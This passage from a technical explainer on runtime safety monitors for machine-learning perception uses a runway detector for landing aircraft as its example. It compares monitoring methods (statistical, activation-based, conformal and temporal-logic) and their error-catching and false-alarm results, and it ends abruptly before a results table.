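An out-of-distribution monitor instead compares each new picture with statistics learned from the training pictures. Dario and colleagues used brightness, saturation, the amount of edge detail, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. This monitor doesn't use the model's output, so it measures only how unusual the picture is.

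A monitor has to examine the model's internal activity or its output to catch errors on familiar pictures. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring. The other two monitors are still needed because this one relies on evidence from the model itself, and a badly blurred picture can disturb that evidence along with the answer. Dario and colleagues therefore run the monitors in sequence, checking the domain first, then the picture, and finally the model.

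Many published "out-of-distribution detectors" use signals from inside the model, and Dario and colleagues reclassify these as out-of-model-scope monitors. The monitor can't distinguish whether an odd internal value comes from a strange picture or from an ordinary one that the model has processed incorrectly. The distinction matters because more varied training pictures may fix the first problem, while the second may require a different model.

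In practice the regions are less separate than this suggests. A foggy picture is outside the runway detector's domain by definition, but the domain monitor checked only the approach path, so it could not reject the artificial fog that Dario and colleagues added. The monitor of picture statistics had to detect it instead. An engineer who assigns one monitor to each region should also check that each monitor receives the measurements it needs to recognise its region.

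### What to specify for each monitored condition

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five things engineers should specify for every monitored condition. The table applies them to the corner check, using invented rates and limits.

| Item to specify | Example for the landing aircraft |
|---|---|
| Assumption or constraint | The marked corners belong to the intended runway |
| Signal and update rate | Mismatch between marked and recalculated corners, ten times a second |
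| Threshold or decision rule | Mismatch above a fixed limit in three successive pictures |
| Response and deadline | Stop steering by the camera within half a second |
| Authority that confirms or resolves the event | The pilot, who continues on other instruments or goes around |

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's entries cover roughly the first three rows. They handle responses through a separate review of the safety case, which suits a monitor that counts missed pedestrians over weeks. An in-flight monitor needs its alarm deadline specified from the start, because an alarm is useless once the aircraft can no longer avoid the danger.

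The time available depends on the aircraft's distance from the runway. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft has about 79 seconds left at the outer edge of the detector's domain, 3 nautical miles from the runway, and 2 seconds at the inner edge, 0.08 nautical miles away. Waiting for three bad pictures instead of one takes another 0.2 seconds. That is a sensible way to reduce false alarms early in the approach, but it uses a tenth of the time left at the inner edge, so engineers might want a different rule there.

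A threshold also discards information, because a mismatch just under the limit is accepted in the same way as a mismatch of zero. Recording the measured value as well would let engineers see a gradual decline across many flights. *CUBICS* criticises existing monitors because they typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint and do not estimate the probability of failure. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests watching for repeated replanning, longer task times, less secure grasps and more frequent human intervention. Any of these can show that safety margins are shrinking before a failure occurs.

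Monitors can also fail because their information is outdated, their thresholds are wrong, or they produce so many alerts that people ignore them. The survey recommends specifying in advance what happens when a monitor fails, and keeping safety-critical protection on the machine in case it loses contact with a remote service.

### The NIST categories

A broader scheme comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

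- **Functionality:** whether the system continues to work as intended.
- **Operational:** whether its infrastructure provides consistent service.
- **Human factors:** whether the system is transparent to people and produces high-quality outputs.
- **Security:** where it is vulnerable to attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects promote "human flourishing".

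Reliability falls under both functionality and operational monitoring, because a wrong bounding box and a frozen computer both interrupt correct service. Integrity has no category of its own, since a replaced weight file would be a security matter, while a bit flipped by radiation fits better under operational monitoring. Assessing dependability requires failure counts from several categories and a decision about how many failures are acceptable. Compliance and large-scale impacts do not clearly correspond to any of the four attributes.

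NIST also has no separate category for operating conditions, which are the first thing to monitor on a landing aircraft. This is probably because Rao and colleagues were concerned mainly with generative AI, such as chatbots, which has no altitude limit or approach path. Their scheme is more useful to an organisation reviewing a product over months than to an engineer choosing a signal to check ten times a second.

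Two of the practical problems they report do apply to vehicles. One is that logs are scattered across different computers. A driverless car might store its sensor data on board, while the control centre records the remote helper's instructions and the supplier keeps the history of model versions. Unless these records share accurate times and vehicle identifiers, investigators may be unable to connect a complaint with the image that caused it. The other problem is that survey responses are a poor estimate of how often the system fails, because, as a workshop participant warned, users tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy.

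### The shortage of correct answers

Nearly all these signals are substitutes for the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. Rao and colleagues report that the ground truth is often delayed, costly or unavailable during operation. This is a problem for the proposal to monitor accuracy, because calculating accuracy requires the correct answers. It also affects Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's count of missed pedestrians, because a detector cannot count the people it failed to detect. Someone has to find them through another sensor, a review of recordings or an incident report.

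Naveed and colleagues describe several substitutes for measuring accuracy. A monitor can use the model's uncertainty, compare the model's answers with those of a second model, or use another model trained to predict errors. It can also look for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in the mix of answers. None of these is equivalent to accuracy. For example, drift may leave the model's performance unchanged, and two models can agree on the same wrong answer.

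Some ground truth becomes available later. After a landing, engineers could reconstruct the flight path from precise satellite and motion records and calculate where the runway's corners should have appeared in every picture. These positions come too late to use during that flight, but engineers can use them to assess how well the monitor worked. PASS provides this kind of independent reference in simulation, so developers can measure a model's errors while they design a monitor.

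When choosing which flights to reconstruct, the operator needs to include a random sample of pictures that the monitor accepted, as well as approaches on which it raised an alarm. An operator who reviews only the alarms to save money can count false alarms but will never find a wrong position that the monitor accepted. The sampled pictures should preferably come from different flights, because successive pictures are so similar. If 1,000 independent pictures contained no errors, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among accepted pictures was below about 0.3 per cent.

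## How can a monitor tell that the model is probably wrong?

A monitor doesn't have the correct answer during operation, so it needs indirect evidence that the model is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four kinds: a separate source of information such as another sensor, knowledge of how the world works, consistency between successive outputs, and the activity inside the neural network. Monitors of conventional software can use all of these except the last.

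Dario and colleagues monitored a small YOLOv5 detector, one of a family of models that find objects in a single pass over the picture. They further trained an already trained version on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and set aside 1,458 pictures of five other runways to tune it. Pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have let them check the model on near-copies of its training pictures.

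They count a bounding box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true one is at least 0.7. IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the detector places its box 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detection counts as wrong. The 0.7 threshold is strict, since most applications accept 0.5.

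### Rules on position and attitude

The simplest monitor compares six readings of an aircraft's position and orientation with fixed limits before the picture reaches the model. Dario and colleagues limit the distance and approach angle, and allow up to 10 degrees of roll or yaw in either direction and a pitch between level and 8 degrees nose-down. The monitor accepts the picture only if every reading is within its limits, so an aircraft in a 12-degree roll fails the check even if the other five readings are within theirs.

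*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar monitor, flown on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The drone used a model to detect people on the landing pad, and the monitor checked that the drone stayed between 20 and 50 metres in altitude, flew no faster than 10 metres per second, and kept its camera within 10 degrees of vertical. The drone's satellite receiver reported height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, but how large a person appears to the camera depends on height above the ground. The monitor had to subtract the terrain height, which it read from a stored map.

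These rules cannot detect errors that stay within the limits. They also depend on the sensors, so a satellite receiver that reports a plausible but wrong position can make the monitor accept a picture it should reject.

### Statistical limits on the picture

Dario and colleagues' second monitor reduces each picture to four numbers between 0 and 1. They took the idea from the air-taxi work, in which Torens and colleagues chose which properties to measure after interviewing experts on machine perception.

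| Property | Calculation | What a low value may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey value, divided by 255 | Underexposure |
| Saturation | Mean colour saturation, divided by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | Entropy of the grey values, divided by 8 | Poor contrast |
| Edges | Share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after an edge-finding filter | Blur |

The entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, from 0 to 255. It reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally common. A picture that is half pure black and half pure white has an entropy of 1, or 0.125 after dividing by 8.

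The developers calculate the four numbers for every training picture and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each number. They then set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1 per cent. In flight, the monitor rejects a picture if any of its four numbers is outside the limits. If each number is outside its limits for 1 per cent of ordinary pictures, and the numbers vary independently, the monitor's false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent.

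Separate limits also miss unusual combinations. A picture's brightness and amount of edge detail might each be ordinary, even though no training picture was that bright with so few edges. To catch such cases, Torens and colleagues assess all four numbers together using the Mahalanobis distance, explained below.

A larger weakness is that these numbers don't measure what the picture contains. A taxiway across grass can have the same brightness, saturation, entropy and edges as a runway across grass. To recognise unfamiliar content, a monitor has to interpret the picture, which usually takes another neural network. One option is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training pictures. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar pictures badly, so a large rebuilding error serves as a warning.

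### Box abstraction

The third monitor looks inside the detector. It uses a method from Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, who record the range of values that each neuron takes when the network is right and flag any later input that produces a value outside it. The "box" is the region that these ranges enclose, and has nothing to do with the bounding box on the picture. Developers build the monitor after training, without changing the network:

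1. They run the training pictures through the network and record the values in a layer near the output.
2. They keep the values from correct answers and sort them by class.
3. They group similar sets of values into clusters, adding clusters until another one would barely improve the fit.
4. For each cluster, they store the smallest and largest value of every neuron.

In operation, the monitor checks whether the new values lie inside any of the boxes for the predicted class. In an example by Henzinger and colleagues, a layer has two neurons, and four correctly classified inputs of one class produce the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The monitor accepts a new input with values (0.45, 0.50) but raises an alarm for one with (0.45, 0.60).

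Cheng and colleagues give a version with a safety margin δ, in which the limits for neuron i are

mᵢ = min fᵢ(x) − δ and Mᵢ = max fᵢ(x) + δ,

where fᵢ(x) is the neuron's value for picture x, and the minimum and maximum run over the training pictures. A wider margin reduces false alarms and lets more errors through.

Dario and colleagues applied the method to the last layer before the output, which produces one set of values for each bounding box that the detector draws. They built the monitor using only the values from correct detections. It accepts every correct detection used to build it, but this is little evidence of how it will perform on new pictures. An alarm may mean only that there were too few training pictures to cover the normal range.

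An error can also produce values inside a box. In the two-neuron example, (0.31, 0.505) would pass, although it lies in a corner of the box that no training input came near. Using more, smaller boxes reduces this empty space. Like other checks on the detector's output, the method cannot flag a runway that the detector misses altogether.

The stored ranges are also useful for formal verification. Proving a property of a whole vision network is usually too hard, but engineers may be able to prove that no values within the ranges can lead the remaining layers to an unsafe output. The monitor then checks that the values stay within those ranges, as the proof assumes.

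### Distance in feature space

Box abstraction checks each neuron separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of values. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The values (2, 2) are then fairly ordinary and (2, −2) are very unusual, but a single box from −3 to 3 on both neurons accepts both.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the relationship into account. Its square is

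D²(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ).

Here φ(x) is the list of internal values, or features, for picture x, and μ is their mean over the training pictures. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In the example, D² is 4.2 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2). If the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), D² exceeds 9.2 for only 1 per cent of ordinary pictures, so a monitor with that limit would accept (2, 2) and reject (2, −2). When a model has several classes, the monitor calculates the distance to each class's mean and uses the smallest.

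The usual form of the method assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance matrix. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that many strong image classifiers violate both assumptions. The length of the feature vector, ‖φ(x)‖, varied far more than it would under a Gaussian, and images with short vectors received small distances whether or not they resembled the training data. This helps explain why the method often accepts plain black or other single-colour images, which cause little activity in the network.

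Dividing each feature vector by its own length before calculating the means, the covariance matrix and the distances improved detection consistently across 44 classifiers. The runway detector has only one class, so assuming a shared covariance matrix does no harm, but its features may still be far from Gaussian. Rescaling doesn't help if the network processes a taxiway just as it would a runway, because the taxiway's features are then typical of a runway and the distance is small.

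### Confidence and energy

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σₖ exp(fₖ).

The monitor that needs the least computation rejects an answer if the largest probability is too low. Cheng and colleagues showed its weakness by training networks to recognise handwritten digits and then giving them 10,000 pictures of clothing. In about 4,000 cases, the network assigned some digit a probability of at least 0.95. The network has no "none of these" option, so its probabilities for the ten digits must add up to one even when the picture shows clothing.

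Softmax also discards useful information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Take a model with two classes, runway and taxiway. Logits of 10 and 6 make "runway" 98.2 per cent probable, and so do logits of 2 and −2, although the evidence for either class is much weaker in the second pair. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed using a score that keeps this difference. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) writes it as

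E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T),

where the temperature T is a constant that developers choose. With T = 1, the energy is −10.02 for the strong pair of logits and −2.02 for the weak pair. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar picture, so a monitor with a limit of −5 would reject only the weak pair.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods on pictures of plant diseases, also describes a version that retrains the model. The training penalises the model for assigning high energy to familiar pictures or low energy to unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between the two groups' energies. This training needs examples of unfamiliar pictures, and the ones developers collect may not resemble those the aircraft encounters.

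Energy is less useful for a detector whose only class is "runway". With a single logit f, E = −f, so ranking detections by energy gives the same order as ranking them by a confidence score calculated from that logit. Neither score can reveal an error that produces a large logit, such as mistaking a taxiway for a runway because the two look very similar.

### Predicted uncertainty and the shape of the runway

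The corner check by Valentin and colleagues tests the model's confidence against geometry. For each of the eight corner coordinates, their network outputs a position and a standard deviation σₖ, its predicted typical error size. Training penalises the network for making larger errors than it predicted and for predicting needlessly large errors.

From the mismatch rₖ that remains in each coordinate after the position fit, the software calculates

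S = Σₖ (rₖ/σₖ)².

If the errors are independent, Gaussian and as large as predicted, S follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The probability that S exceeds a value s is then e^(−s/2), so a limit of 9.2 gives false alarms on 1 per cent of pictures.

That figure holds only if the predicted uncertainties are accurate. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing every σₖ by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. If the true errors were 20 per cent larger than predicted and nobody corrected for it, S would be 1.44 times too large on average, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Uncertainties that are too large reduce false alarms but make the check less sensitive.

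The check was tested on a copy of a real mistake, in which the network had placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. When this error was introduced into all the validation pictures, S clearly separated the altered cases from the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the check detects errors that distort the runway's shape, but errors that move all the corners consistently still pass.

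### Disagreement between models

A monitor can also run a second detector on the same picture and raise an alarm if the IoU of the two bounding boxes is too low. With an ensemble of more than two models, it can measure how much their answers vary. A related technique, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one model several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much its answers vary.

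The method works only if the models make different mistakes. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, compared two versions of YOLO on the public runway collection that Dario and colleagues also used. They found no clear correlation between the two models' IoU with the true runway, which is encouraging. However, both models were very accurate on these pictures, so most of the differences were probably between two roughly correct bounding boxes. This monitor cannot detect a gross error that both models make, such as choosing the same taxiway, and the comparison provides little evidence of how often that would happen.

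### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Unlike the scores described so far, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee about how often the model is right. It measures the model's errors on pictures with known answers, then adds a margin to new predictions that is large enough to cover most of those errors. It works with any trained model and any shape of error distribution.

Zouzou and colleagues use it to enlarge the detector's bounding box until it probably contains the whole runway. An ordinary detector rarely achieves this, because its training rewards overlap with the runway, and a bounding box that cuts off one corner can still overlap very well. The next stage of a landing system may crop the picture to the bounding box and look for the corners there, so a missing corner matters. The procedure has four steps:

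1. Choose the acceptable error probability α and collect n calibration pictures that played no part in training.
2. For each picture and each side of the bounding box, calculate how many pixels the true edge lies outside the predicted one. The score is negative if the true edge lies inside.
3. For each side, sort the n scores and take the one at position k = (1 − α/4)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. In operation, move each side outwards by its chosen score.

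With α = 0.3 and 199 calibration pictures, k is 0.925 × 200 = 185, so the margin for each side is the 185th smallest of its 199 scores. If a new picture comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible ranks among the others. The chance that the margin is large enough is therefore at least 185/200, or 92.5 per cent, for each side. Four sides that each fail at most 7.5 per cent of the time cannot together fail more than 30 per cent of the time. This gives the guarantee

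P(true box lies inside enlarged box) ≥ 1 − α.

In the experiment with α = 0.3, one version of the method moved the sides of the bounding boxes outwards by 6 to 12 pixels on average. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 77 per cent of cases, above the guaranteed 70. The difference probably arises because the method adds up the failure rates of the four sides as if no two sides ever failed together.

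A 70 per cent guarantee is far too weak for landing an aircraft, and stronger guarantees need more calibration pictures. Because the position k cannot exceed n, α = 0.01 requires at least 399 pictures, and α = 0.00001 requires about 400,000. The margin also grows as α shrinks, so the bounding box may become too loose to be useful.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the condition that the new picture could swap places with any calibration picture without changing the probabilities. Fog, a replacement camera or a pale runway in the desert breaks this condition. The detector's errors may then be much larger than those in the calibration set, but the margin stays the same and the calculation does not reveal the change. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and point to newer variants designed to withstand some changes in the data. A monitor of picture statistics can help by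 rejecting pictures that clearly differ from the calibration set.

Even in unchanged conditions, the probability is an average over all pictures. A detector could meet a 90 per cent guarantee while covering nearly every runway at close range and far fewer at a distance. The method also can't identify which individual detections are bad, because it adds the same fixed margin to good and bad ones. To work as a monitor, it needs a further rule, such as rejecting a picture when the enlarged bounding box is too big to give a precise position.

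Developers can use the same ranking argument to set the alarm threshold of another monitor. For example, they can calculate the Mahalanobis distance for n ordinary pictures, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and use the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. On average, at most a share α of new ordinary pictures will then raise an alarm. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many errors the monitor will catch.

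### Consistency over time

A landing aircraft photographs the same runway repeatedly, so a sudden change in the detector's output is suspicious. At 70 metres per second and ten pictures a second, the aircraft moves 7 metres between pictures. From one picture to the next, the runway should appear about 0.13 per cent larger when the aircraft is 3 nautical miles away, and about 5 per cent larger when it is 0.08 nautical miles away. A monitor can compare the growth of the bounding box with this expected growth, if it also allows for any roll or turn between pictures.

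Cheng and colleagues describe monitors that look for objects that vanish or change class from one picture to the next. Another version divides the picture into regions and records the sizes and positions of objects found in each region during training. It raises an alarm when a new detection doesn't match anything recorded for its region. All these checks use only the model's outputs. They cannot detect a steady error, such as a bounding box that has followed the taxiway smoothly since the start of the approach.

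### Rules in temporal logic

Engineers can write such checks precisely in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within two steps" to ordinary logic. Software can then turn each check into a monitor.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) uses rules to monitor a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground along the centre line of a runway. One rule checks that the network's estimate of the distance from the line always stays within a limit. Another raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees does not fall to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds. The delay gives the steering time to correct brief errors before an alarm is raised.

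For the runway detector, let d be the number of pixels by which the centre of the bounding box jumps sideways between pictures, after correction for the aircraft's own motion. An engineer might require that whenever d exceeds 20, it returns to 10 or less within the next two pictures:

always (d > 20 → within 2 pictures, d ≤ 10).

Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, also gives the rule's robustness, which is the distance from being broken. A picture can satisfy this rule in two ways. Either its own jump is small enough, with a margin of 20 − d, or d settles in time, with a margin equal to the best value of 10 − d among that picture and the next two. The larger margin counts. Suppose six successive pictures give jumps of 4, 7, 26, 14, 6 and 5 pixels. The last two are needed to judge the first four:

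| Picture | Jump d | 20 − d | Best 10 − d, up to two pictures ahead | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 26 | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Because the rule must always hold, its robustness is the smallest number in the last column, 4 pixels. The jump in picture 3 was too large, but the bounding box had settled by picture 5, with 4 pixels to spare. If the jump in picture 5 had been 13 instead of 6, the margin for picture 3 would have been −3, and the monitor would have reported that the rule was broken by 3 pixels.

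Robustness lets engineers see when a rule is close to failing. Because the rule looks ahead, the monitor can judge picture 3 only when picture 5 arrives, 0.2 seconds and 14 metres later. Cheng and colleagues describe a way to reduce this delay. A trained model predicts the coming values, and conformal prediction bounds its errors. The monitor can then estimate whether the rule will hold before the values arrive, but it also depends on the exchangeability condition.

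The notation doesn't help engineers choose the numbers. He and colleagues ran their steering system in a flight simulator from many starting positions and headings. Almost every run broke a limit of 30 feet from the centre line, and about half broke a limit of 40 feet. A limit that normal operation keeps breaking is useless as an alarm, but with a very generous one, the aircraft could leave the runway before the alarm sounds. A temporal rule also catches only the patterns its author thought of.

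### Access and running cost

The methods differ in what they need from the detector and how much computation they add. For example, a manufacturer that buys its detector as a sealed product may not have access to the internal values that box abstraction needs.

| Method | Needs access to | Work for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude rules | Navigation and motion sensors | Six range checks |
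| Picture statistics | The camera picture | A few passes over the pixels |
| Box abstraction | Values in an internal layer | Two comparisons per neuron for each stored box |
| Mahalanobis distance | Values in an internal layer | About d² multiplications for d features |
| Confidence or energy | Confidence score or logits | One short calculation |
| Corner check | Corners with uncertainties, camera geometry, runway dimensions | A small fitting problem |
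| Disagreement | The camera picture and a second model | At least one more full run of a detector |
| Conformal margin | The bounding box, and labelled pictures beforehand | Four additions |
| Consistency and temporal rules | Recent outputs | A few comparisons and some memory |

Most of these methods take little computation. With 1,024 features, the Mahalanobis distance takes about a million multiplications, while the smaller of Zouzou and colleagues' two detectors performs about 16 billion operations on each picture. Measuring disagreement takes much more computation because it requires running a second model. Their larger detector needs 45 billion operations, so running both takes almost four times as much computation as running the smaller one alone.

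The burden of monitoring also multiplies in a system with many sensors and models. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues therefore recommend working out which failures are plausible at each point in the system and placing monitors only where they are needed. They add that monitors are software and need testing too. This is easier than testing the model, because a monitor's output is yes or no. Developers can blur or darken ordinary pictures and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. This test shows whether the monitor recognises altered pictures. The detector may still handle many of those pictures correctly, so developers also have to compare the alarms with the detector's actual errors.

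## How many model errors do monitors catch, and how many false alarms do they raise?

Developers can compare a monitor's alarms with the detector's actual errors only on pictures for which they know the right answer. For this comparison, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures:

- **Safety gain (SG):** the danger that the monitor removes.
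- **Residual hazard (RH):** the danger that remains despite the monitor.
- **Availability cost (AC):** the useful service that the system loses because of the monitor.

In their general form, the measures score what happens after a model's output, once for safety and once for progress with the task. Safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is the gap between the monitored system's average safety score and that of a system whose model is never wrong, so safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model on its own. Availability cost is the drop in the task score caused by adding the monitor. The scores can give more weight to missing a pedestrian in the road than to missing one on the pavement. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the measures because ordinary accuracy figures treat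 every error as equally hazardous.

Engineers can rarely calculate everything that follows from one picture, so Dario and colleagues used a simpler version for the runway detector. They treat each picture separately and count it as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that doesn't match it. For n pictures,

SG = (wrong and rejected) / n,

RH = (wrong and accepted) / n,

AC = (right and rejected) / n.

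The share of errors the monitor catches is SG/(SG + RH), the share of rejections that are justified is SG/(SG + AC), and the error rate among accepted pictures is RH/(1 − SG − AC).

### Results on 2,212 runway pictures

Dario and colleagues tested their position and attitude rules, picture statistics and box abstraction on 2,212 synthetic pictures. The table gives their results, as percentages, for the most informative combinations. The last two columns are calculated from the other three.

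| Monitors | Errors caught (SG) | Errors missed (RH) | Rejected although right (AC) | Rejections that were justified | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – | 20.2 |
| Position and attitude rules | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 | 19.6 |
| Picture statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 | 19.9 |
| Box abstraction | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 | 18.1 |
| Rules and box abstraction | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27 | 17.6 |
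| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors catch 48 per cent of the detector's errors. They also reject 39 per cent of the pictures that the detector got right, so the detector was wrong on only about 24 per cent of the pictures they reject. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would catch 41 per cent of the errors. The detector's error rate on the pictures that pass all three monitors is 17.7 per cent, only slightly lower than the 20.2 per cent on the original set.

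Dario and colleagues regard the three monitors as complementary because their combined safety gain, 9.7 per cent, is close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7 per cent. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected pictures independently at random, each at its observed rate, would together achieve a gain of 8.6 per cent, which is not much lower. Adding the picture-statistics monitor to the other two rejects another 13 per cent of the pictures, but only about one in six of these extra rejections is justified. Rejecting the same number at random from the pictures that the other two had accepted would have done about as well.

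The table is somewhat unfair to the position and attitude rules. An aircraft outside its permitted approach path should not rely on the detector even if the box is right, because nobody has shown that the detector works there. About a fifth of the test pictures were taken from outside the path, probably a far larger share than on a normal approach. Many slightly misplaced boxes also count as errors because the required overlap is 0.7. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for a safety-critical system.

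The results are slightly inconsistent. The detector reportedly found 78.1 per cent of the runways, and each picture contains exactly one, so it should have been wrong on at least 21.9 per cent of the pictures rather than the reported 20.2 per cent. The difference is too small to change the comparison.

### Unfamiliar pictures are not always wrong answers

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues made 15 altered copies of the test set by adding brightness, fog, noise or one of two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The monitor based on picture statistics missed no errors in six of the copies because it rejected every picture in five of them and 99.8 per cent in the sixth.

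Rejecting every picture makes sense under the strongest noise, where the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of them. In the strongest fog, the monitor rejected 95 per cent of the pictures, which was wasteful because the detector was still right on 71 per cent. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the detector's error rate nearly doubled to 39 per cent, but the monitor rejected only 19 per cent of the pictures. The detector was wrong less often on the rejected pictures (31 per cent) than on the accepted ones (41 per cent).

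Box abstraction performed poorly on most of the altered pictures. Under the strongest noise, it caught only 6 per cent of the errors. The detector probably drew no box on many of these pictures, so the monitor had nothing to check.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that unfamiliar inputs are a poor stand-in for model errors. Using two neural networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving it the correct labels, then counted how many of the networks' errors it would catch.

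In the easiest sets, the unfamiliar images showed objects from classes the model had never learned, so all its answers on them were wrong. The perfect detector still usually missed more than 7 per cent of the errors, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct answers. For example, one level of added brightness lowered a model's accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent, so if a monitor rejected every image at that level, four in five of its alarms would be false.

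The choice of test also changed which monitors looked best. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, box abstraction clearly caught the largest share of model errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it recognises unfamiliar images could therefore choose the wrong one.

Later research has mostly strengthened this case. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) evaluates monitors by whether they reject wrong answers, regardless of how familiar the input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common methods are unsound even for recognising unfamiliar inputs, because a model can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous picture, and a familiar picture can have unusual internal features. Larger models and more training data did not remove the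 problem. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adds that models struggle to tell familiar objects in changed conditions from objects of unknown classes.

Judging monitors by model errors has a limit too, because developers can only include errors they know how to produce. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary data, but can't obtain an absolute detection rate for unknown kinds of input. They can estimate a detection rate for a known cause. If half of all uses outside the intended conditions happen because a car has left Germany, and a location check detects 99 per cent of those, the check detects at least 49.5 per cent of all uses outside the intended conditions. A detection rate for an aircraft monitor also applies only to the kinds of error in the test set.

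### From single pictures to accidents

A monitor that performs well on single images can perform badly in a moving vehicle. Guerin and colleagues, who defined the three measures, showed this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the test car braked if its object detector found someone in a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or if a bounding box appeared too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, with smoke, rain, sun flare and other disturbances in the camera images.

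Judged frame by frame, the monitor caught 76 per cent of the detector's errors and raised false alarms on about 9 per cent of the frames the detector got right. The results for whole runs were much worse. Without the monitor, about 15 per cent of the runs would have ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80 per cent.

A single false alarm had such a large effect because it stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each run lasted 220 frames, so a monitor that raised false alarms on only 1 per cent of frames, independently of one another, would stop the car unnecessarily in 89 per cent of runs. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which no real car can do, so the number of accidents avoided is probably an overestimate.

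False alarms can also reduce safety. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone that had lost track of its position chose an emergency landing zone from a picture of the ground. Their monitor examined each candidate zone at higher resolution and rejected any where it detected a road or building. It caught 80 per cent of the unsafe candidates but reduced the hazard at the final landing zones by only about a third. If the monitor rejected every zone, including good ones, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was. On some pictures, the drone was less safe with the monitor than without it.

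*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore recommends evaluating a monitor as part of the whole system. In a simulator, developers can replay the same scene with and without the monitor and count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

### Warning time in driving tests

Catching an error is useful only if the vehicle still has time to react. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) measured this time by running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Its monitor uses signals from perception, prediction, planning and control to predict whether the car will collide within three seconds. The table shows the monitor's results at two target false-alarm rates.

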